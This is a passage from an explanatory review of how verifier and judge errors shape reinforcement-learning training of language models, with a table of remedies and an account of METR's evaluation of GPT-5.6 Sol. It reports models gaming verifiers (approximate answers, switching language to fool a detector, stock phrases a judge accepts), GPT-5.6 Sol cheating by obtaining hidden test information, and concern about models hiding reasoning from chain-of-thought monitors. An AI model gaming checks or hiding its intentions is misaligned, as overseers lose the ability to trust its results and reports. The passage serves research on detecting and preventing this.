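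A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how well training against it will go. The verifier that accepted answers within 10% of the right one had a false-acceptance rate near 100% by about step 50, because the model had learned to give approximate answers. In another test, the researchers narrowed that range to cover only errors on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it went worse, apparently because the models learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

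Models can also learn to avoid false rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo learned to write in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models had to produce some correct answers that passed before they could improve, so a model would learn nothing about a type of problem if the verifier rejected every answer to it.

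Researchers deliberately added these errors to an easy task, but real judges have caused similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of a model's outputs became a stock opening phrase that its judge was prone to accept. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Real false acceptances don't always cause such failures. In one study, a model trained with weak code tests received a training reward that was 8.4 points too high, but its accuracy on new tasks barely changed. The wrong programs that passed shared no feature that the model could easily learn to reproduce.

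#### Why the evidence is narrow

Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the main results come from a single run, or from one model paired with one judge. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers that developers use for long tasks with tools, but no study of training a model against those verifiers.

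Gupta and Joshi compared the direction of the results, not their size, because the studies differed too much in models and training methods. They took their distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues. The other studies fit this distinction well, but most tested only one kind of error. The evidence strongly supports the claim that an error's pattern can matter more than its frequency. A developer of a much larger model can't use it to estimate how likely a particular judge is to cause a collapse.

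### Remedies and the errors they fix

Developers need one remedy when a checker rejects too many right answers and another when a model has learned to fool a judge. The table compares five remedies, using Gupta and Joshi's figures.

| Remedy | Error in the tests | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust training for known error rates | False rejections that depend on format | A score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 | Fails when the answer key contains the model's own mistakes |
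| Let a second model review rejected answers | False rejections by rule-based checkers | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher, for 6% more time per step | The second model may accept wrong answers |
| Retrain the judge on outputs that fooled it | False acceptances that the model had learned to produce | Prevented all eight collapses | New outputs still fooled the judge 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repair the weakest tests | Wrong programs that pass | Repairing 18 sets of tests removed about half the false acceptances | Covers only the tests that someone has audited |
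| Use a trusted verifier for some training steps | False acceptances that cause a plateau or collapse | Prevented most of the damage | The model keeps the bad habit |

The first two remedies can work together. Cai and colleagues kept a fast rule-based checker as the main source of rewards and sent about a tenth of its rejections to a small language model. The training program uses the small model's verdicts to estimate how often the checker rejects right answers, then adjusts for that rate. The gain of more than 10 points in the table comes from experiments with errors the researchers had inserted. With real checkers, the gain over uncorrected rule-based rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

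Adding a model judge to reduce false rejections can introduce false acceptances, and the model being trained can then learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Huang and colleagues had found that model judges recognise more right answers than rules do, but they saw this problem when they trained a model against a judge tuned for the task. The model's reward kept rising but stopped tracking its true accuracy after about 450 steps. A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers is therefore not always better for training.

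Egashira and colleagues found that where an imperfect verifier had caused a plateau, using a correct verifier on one training step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost progress. The models usually kept using the trigger, but they combined it with sound arithmetic. The imperfect verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the correct verifier's verdicts. Preventing a collapse took a correct verifier on every second step, which would be expensive if each verdict needed an expert.

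Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against a model learning during training to produce wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and each study covered one task or a few models. No remedy has yet worked against this problem, random errors and fixed errors in the answer key together. A developer therefore has to keep checking samples of the model's current outputs with a verifier that was not used in training.

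### One model with three scores

Evaluators face a related problem when a finished model passes their tests without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its software task suite. The suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR uses them to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

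METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On its standard setup, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated. On one task, for example, the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and on another it found the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

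| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The model and its attempts were the same each time, so the whole difference comes from how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure underestimates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model got past the tests, which isn't the ability METR wanted to measure. Leaving those attempts out isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

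METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was fairly open. It credits OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A monitor that reads this reasoning is also a verifier, and a model trained to satisfy it might learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. METR says it could be more worried by a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.
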